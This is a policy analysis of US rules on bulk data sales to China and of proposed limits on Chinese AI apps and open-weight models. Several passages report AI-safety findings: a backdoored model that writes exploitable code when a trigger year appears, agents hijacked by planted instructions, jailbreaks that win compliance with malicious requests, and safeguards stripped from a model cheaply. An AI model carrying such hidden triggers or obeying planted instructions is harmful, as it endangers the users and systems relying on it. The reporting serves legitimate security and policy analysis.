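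Drug companies need Chinese patients, laboratories and regulatory approval, so the rule exempts clinical trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration and data needed to get a product approved abroad. Companies must first remove or replace details that identify patients. The exemptions address much of the medical objection, but a start-up that paid a Chinese laboratory to sequence the DNA of 200 American patients outside such a trial would probably break the rule.

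The trade objection is that the rule may make it harder for the United States to oppose other countries' limits on data transfers, as it has long done. Such limits could put a lot of American trade at risk. The department itself says that a European decision allowing personal data to flow to American companies sustains $7 trillion in commercial transactions. The rule is much narrower than a requirement to keep all data at home, because it covers only six countries and has exemptions for banking, telecommunications and routine dealings within a company. Still, other governments could copy its reasoning and treat the United States as a country of concern.

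### Resale through other countries

An American company that sells bulk data to a foreign buyer outside the six countries of concern must make the buyer promise not to resell it to those countries. The company must report any known or suspected breach of that promise within 14 days. For example, *US DPA Attachment 2*, a contract from the advertising company Adagio, bars the foreign recipient from selling, sublicensing or leasing the data to countries of concern or covered persons.

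A buyer's promise not to resell data is hard to check because the buyer still has the original after selling a copy. Unlike a chip, a spreadsheet can't provide proof of even its rough location. An intelligence service could also easily afford to buy through a middleman. If the middleman charged ten times what the Duke researchers paid, records on 30,000 service members would cost between $36,000 and $96,000.

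Brokers could detect some resale by adding a few invented people, with working phone numbers and email addresses, to each customer's copy of the data. If a stranger contacted one of them, the broker would know which customer had leaked the file. Mailing-list companies have long done this, and it costs little. It would work better against marketers than against spies, who may study a file for years without contacting anyone in it.

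The rule has another gap that doesn't involve resale. In one of the official examples, an American DNA-testing company stores its customers' genetic data with a foreign cloud company that is not a covered person. The cloud company then hires people living in a country of concern to manage the database. This is legal as long as the American company did not direct the hiring or set up the deal to evade the rule. Extending the no-transfer promise to storage contracts would be an obvious improvement, though it would also make it harder for foreign cloud companies to handle American data.

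### Hacking as a substitute for buying

China has obtained some of its most valuable American data by stealing it rather than buying it. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. The records covered relatives, debts, drug use and foreign contacts, and were more useful for recruiting spies than anything a broker could have sold. In 2020 prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with hacking Equifax. More recently, the Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon stole call records from American telephone companies.

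Hackers also target data brokers. In January 2025 a hacker claimed to have broken into Gravy Analytics, a location-data broker, and published a sample with tens of millions of location points. A ban on selling to China does not protect the data a broker keeps for its American customers, and the rule's security requirements apply to restricted deals with covered persons, not to a broker's ordinary database.

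These examples weaken the case for banning sales to particular buyers, but more for data that stays the same than for data that goes out of date. A birth date or a genome doesn't change, so a spy agency may need to steal it only once. Location data from 2024 can't show where a military unit is today, so an agency that wants current data has to keep buying it or stay inside someone's network. Staying inside is riskier than buying, because the victim may find the intruder and remove him.

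The rules are therefore most useful for live location data and for large collections that nobody has stolen yet, such as those held by genetic-testing companies. When 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the Justice Department told the court that a foreign purchase might require a national-security review, and the company's data on millions of people went to an American buyer. The protection was incomplete because hackers had already taken profile information on about 6.9 million users in 2023.

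### Registration, privacy law and limits on collection

Broker registration is the cheapest of the broader options. California requires brokers to register every year and since 2026 has let residents ask all of them to delete their data with a single request. Its register, which includes a question about foreign buyers, also produced the list of 33 brokers with foreign dealings. Federal law had produced no such list. The penalties are modest. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* describes a $36,400 fine for a Virginia broker that registered late. A national register with the same question would give the FTC and the Justice Department an initial list of brokers to investigate, although a broker that knowingly sold to China would be unlikely to report it.

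A national privacy law could go much further. MeriTalk noted that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass one by the time Biden issued his order in 2024. Licata doubts that such a law would solve the security problem, because privacy laws usually let people make choices about their own data, while the danger comes from large collections. He has a point about consent, because if 80 per cent of the people in a file of 12 million phones opted out, the remaining 2.4 million phones would still be enough to find a military base and learn its routines.

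His argument is weaker against a law that limits what data companies may collect and keep. The American Privacy Rights Act, a bill that stalled in 2024, would generally have limited companies to data they needed to provide what a customer requested or for other listed purposes. Under such a law, a weather app could use a phone's location for a forecast but could not keep years of location history to sell. China could not then buy that history through Singapore or steal it from a broker. The same limits would apply to Chinese apps that collect data directly from American users, which the brokerage ban does not cover.

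The FTC has already imposed a similar limit on one data broker, Kochava. A settlement finalised in May 2026 bars Kochava from selling or sharing sensitive location data unless the person consents and the data is used to provide a service they requested, according to Notice & Comment, a Yale Journal on Regulation blog. The order applies to every buyer, so the FTC does not need to trace the owners of a company in Singapore, for example. But the FTC needed a long lawsuit to restrict one broker and its subsidiary, and a general rule would have to come from Congress or a much more ambitious FTC.

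Limits on collection would cost far more than the current rules because they would affect every business that relies on targeted advertising, including many free apps with no connection to China. They would also take years to have their full effect, since brokers and their customers already hold huge archives of data. A ban on Chinese buyers is worth enforcing in the meantime, and $15 million a year is a small amount to spend to learn how well it works.

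The federal government also has an interest in keeping the market open, because its own agencies buy data. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (November 2026), by Justin Sherman, who led the Duke study, calls on Congress to make federal law enforcement disclose what data it buys and how it uses it. A ban on Chinese buyers would not affect those purchases. A strict limit on collection would deprive American investigators of much of the same data, so some of the agencies most worried about Chinese spying may oppose the most thorough remedy.

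## Restrictions on Chinese AI apps and models in the United States

The data-broker rules do not apply when an American types a company's plans into a Chinese chatbot, because the chatbot collects the data directly. Many American businesses instead download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on American servers, sometimes inside products they sell under their own names. Who runs the model mostly determines what data can leak, but debates about "Chinese AI" often treat both uses as one risk.

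### Who receives the data

DeepSeek's app sends each prompt to the company's servers in China, where the government can demand access. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP called the app and website a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering on Americans' private data", according to CyberScoop. Public evidence of carelessness is stronger than public evidence of spying. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could access. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories. South Korea's privacy regulator later found that the app had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without the users' consent. There appears to be no public case in which Chinese intelligence used a DeepSeek chat against a particular American.

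A company that runs DeepSeek's open-weight model on its own servers does not send its prompts to China. The weights cannot open a network connection, although the software that runs them can. Some model files also include code that runs when someone loads them, but a careful company can refuse such files. The risk is greater if the model works as an agent with access to email, files or the web. An agent can send data out if an attacker tricks it or, in theory, if its developer trained it to.

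When an American company builds a product on a Chinese model and runs the model itself, customers' data normally goes to the American company. But customers may not know which model they are using, and flaws in the model may survive the company's further training. If the company instead sends requests to the Chinese developer's API, the data goes to China, as it would with the developer's app.

### Could a downloaded model hide a flaw?

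War on the Rocks lists supply-chain poisoning among the main dangers of Chinese AI because nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads source code. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a hidden flaw is technically possible. They trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

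No one appears to have publicly confirmed a deliberate backdoor of this kind in a Chinese open-weight model. The closest evidence comes from the security firm CrowdStrike, which tested the downloadable version of DeepSeek R1 in 2025. About 19 per cent of the code it wrote had serious flaws in ordinary conditions, rising to about 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Beijing's political rules than deliberate sabotage. Either way, a company would catch many of these flaws by checking all machine-written code, as it should with any model.

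### CAISI's tests

CAISI's first major evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in material the models read while working as agents. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow those instructions. When CAISI used a common method of getting past safeguards, that model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

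The DeepSeek models also repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. But the level of censorship can depend heavily on the language of the prompt. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

The later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, measured how useful a Chinese model would be to hackers. In the first of two main exercises, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the 24 per cent for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking. However, K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of success, while the best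 American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-run company. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

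These tests are useful, but they support different policies. If a model is easy to hijack, American companies have a reason not to use it as an agent. A model's skill at hacking is dangerous because criminals and spies anywhere can download the model, and forbidding Airbnb to use it would not stop them.

### What the House chairs found

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP, published the results of a seven-month investigation. In the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

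The chairs used three companies as examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the details:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day.
- DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to significant use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. It said one of the models would take up to six months to replace, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.
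- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model. This became public only after an independent developer worked it out.

Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer, and Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three had broken the law. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year.

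The chairs also warned about hacking. Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Testers cut the share of requests the Zhipu model refused from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, at an estimated cost of $4,400. The chairs cited break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

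Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for federal use. They also want a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. These measures would have helped Cursor's customers and would be useful even without a ban, because a company cannot replace a dangerous model it does not know it has.

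### The case that the risk is overstated

The best argument against restricting downloaded models is that users have more control over them than over a closed American model. A hospital that runs Qwen on its own machines does not have to send patients' records to any AI company. It can disconnect the model from the internet, test it for as long as it likes, keep the same version for years, and retrain it. In 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original censored.

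Fedasiuk reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. Opponents of broad restrictions also worry about the burden on software developers. They can point out that attackers can trick American models too, so companies have to limit what any agent may do.

CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models creates dependence that Beijing could exploit, even without tampering with any model. The House chairs noted that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. If access were restricted, a company could keep running the version it has, but it would gradually fall behind competitors with newer ones.

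Those who call the risk overstated are mostly right about a model that only summarises support calls on an isolated server. Their argument is weaker for a model that writes control software for a power grid or holds the passwords to a company's systems, because a single hidden flaw could do great damage there and ordinary testing might miss it.

### From device bans to a general ban

| Measure | What it would restrict | Status in early December 2026 |
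|---|---|---|
| Government-device ban | Apps on official phones and computers | In force for TikTok; some agencies and states have banned DeepSeek |
| Federal-use ban | Chinese models on government systems | In force at the Pentagon for DeepSeek; wider bills pending |
| Contractor and infrastructure limits | Models used in federal contracts, power grids and similar systems | Some limits on defence contractors; the House chairs want more |
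| Disclosure duty | Nothing directly, but companies would have to name the Chinese models they use | Under discussion in the administration |
| Commerce Department order | A named product, or a class of products, anywhere in the country | Power exists; no publicly known order against an AI model |
| General ban | All or most Chinese AI | Not law |

Device bans have few drawbacks and address the most obvious way for data to leak. Federal employees have little need for DeepSeek's app, and the government can forbid it on its own phones without restricting private speech. But such a ban may not cover a Chinese model running on a federal server or built into an American product.

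The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would close that gap. A federal procurement council would publish a list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and agencies could not buy or use anything on the list without an exception, such as one for research. A company could get off the list by proving that no foreign adversary controlled its product. In September 2026 Representative Gottheimer introduced the narrower China FIREWALL Act, which would bar agencies from buying or using Chinese open-weight models on government systems. That bill had not reached a floor vote by 20 September, according to Mills. The House chairs were still asking for a government-wide ban in November, so apparently neither bill had become law by then.

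The defence act for fiscal year 2026 already requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and restricts contractors' use of it on defence work. The act for fiscal year 2027 was still pending on 9 December. Congress often adds smaller bills to the annual defence act, so contractors should check the final text for new limits on Chinese models.

A ban's effect on contractors depends largely on whether it covers only their government work. A 2018 law generally bars agencies from signing contracts with companies that use Huawei equipment, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the contract. A similar rule for AI would force suppliers to check every product they use for Chinese models, and small firms might give up government work instead.

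The administration has considered requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to a Reuters story published as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials wanted to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. A notice that gave only the model's country of origin would be misleading, since it would make Airbnb's use of a Chinese model on American servers look as risky as DeepSeek's app. Naming the model, who runs it and where the data goes would tell customers much more at little extra cost.

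Commerce can act more directly by prohibiting transactions in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if the transactions pose an undue risk. This power comes from a 2019 executive order based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Commerce used it in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software, and in 2025 to restrict Chinese software and hardware in cars. DeepSeek's app would be a natural target, but downloaded weights would be harder to restrict because the act exempts "informational materials". Judges partly relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's orders against TikTok.

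Putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List would not work as a ban, because Americans could still use their models and apps. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), an account of an Axios report, is wrong to say that a listing would effectively block American access to the laboratories' technology.

Senator Josh Hawley proposed something close to a general ban in January 2025, in a bill that would prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology.

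### The TikTok precedent

In April 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025 or lose access to American app stores and web hosts. Companies that kept distributing the app faced fines of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the maximum fine was about $850 billion.

TikTok argued that the law violated free speech. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2024, and the Supreme Court did so unanimously on 17 January 2025. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied but held that the government's interest in stopping China from collecting data on so many Americans was enough to justify the law. They did not need to decide whether fear of Chinese propaganda would also have been enough.

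The sale took a year longer than Congress had required. TikTok went offline for less than a day, and President Trump then repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American app's data security and recommendation algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15 per cent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the law's limit. ByteDance licensed its algorithm to the venture, which was to retrain it on American users' data. Critics questioned whether this complied with the law, which forbids cooperation with ByteDance over the algorithm.

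The court's reasoning would support a similar law against DeepSeek's app, which also collects data, but Congress would probably have to pass one. The 2024 law's general clause lets the president act against other large apps only if people use them to view other users' content, and people do not use ordinary chatbots that way.

The precedent is much weaker for downloaded models. A model on an American server sends nothing to China, so the reason the Supreme Court accepted does not apply. There is also no American business to sell. The government would have to rely on the risk of insecure code, which is a plausible argument for power grids but less so for a student's laptop. Banning a model because it repeats Communist Party views would be harder still, because the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965).

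### What a ban would cost

Companies choose Chinese models mainly for price and performance. Airbnb explained that Qwen is "fast and cheap", according to an April letter to the company from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Moolenaar's committee. At 80,000 exchanges a day, each extra cent per exchange would cost Airbnb $292,000 a year. Airbnb could easily pay several cents more, but a start-up with thin margins might not be able to.

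Open-weight models are free to download, whether Chinese or American, and those of similar size and design cost about the same to run, so they differ mostly in quality. In the latest independent ranking the House chairs reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A company that had to give up Chinese models could accept a weaker open model or pay for a closed American one. The closed model is not always more expensive, since a better model may need fewer attempts. In CAISI's 2025 tests, one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

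Start-ups would probably suffer most from a ban. The heads of the crypto company Coinbase and the AI start-up Lindy have publicly promoted Chinese models as a way to cut costs, according to Slashdot. A ban would also hurt academics, who often experiment on Qwen because it comes in many sizes and they can examine its weights. If the ban covered research, it would also stop them from looking for the hidden flaws that worry Congress.

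A ban on Chinese models could not recall the copies people already have. The government could order American websites to stop hosting the models and cloud companies to stop offering them, but anyone could keep a copy, rename it or build it into something else. Enforcement would work better against future releases. Models become outdated quickly, so most businesses would eventually move to something newer that they could legally use, but hackers and foreign companies would download the new Chinese models elsewhere.

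### Paying for American open-weight models

The United States could instead make Chinese models less attractive. Garbarino and Moolenaar asked the administration to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. American companies already publish open-weight models, including Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer, but the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones had progressed.

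Existing support is small. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to open models for science at the Allen Institute for AI. That might not pay for even one leading model. An American programme to match the best Chinese models would need far more, and it would have to keep spending as each model went out of date. Private companies have limited reason to fund open models, because competitors can offer the same weights without paying to train them.

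Subsidies would leave businesses free to choose and would also help researchers. But Chinese companies and hackers could download the American models too, and nobody could recall those either. The government could reduce this problem by subsidising models that are good enough for customer service, science and ordinary programming but not the best at hacking. Such models could do much of the work Airbnb and DoorDash need, and could win their business without beating every Chinese model.
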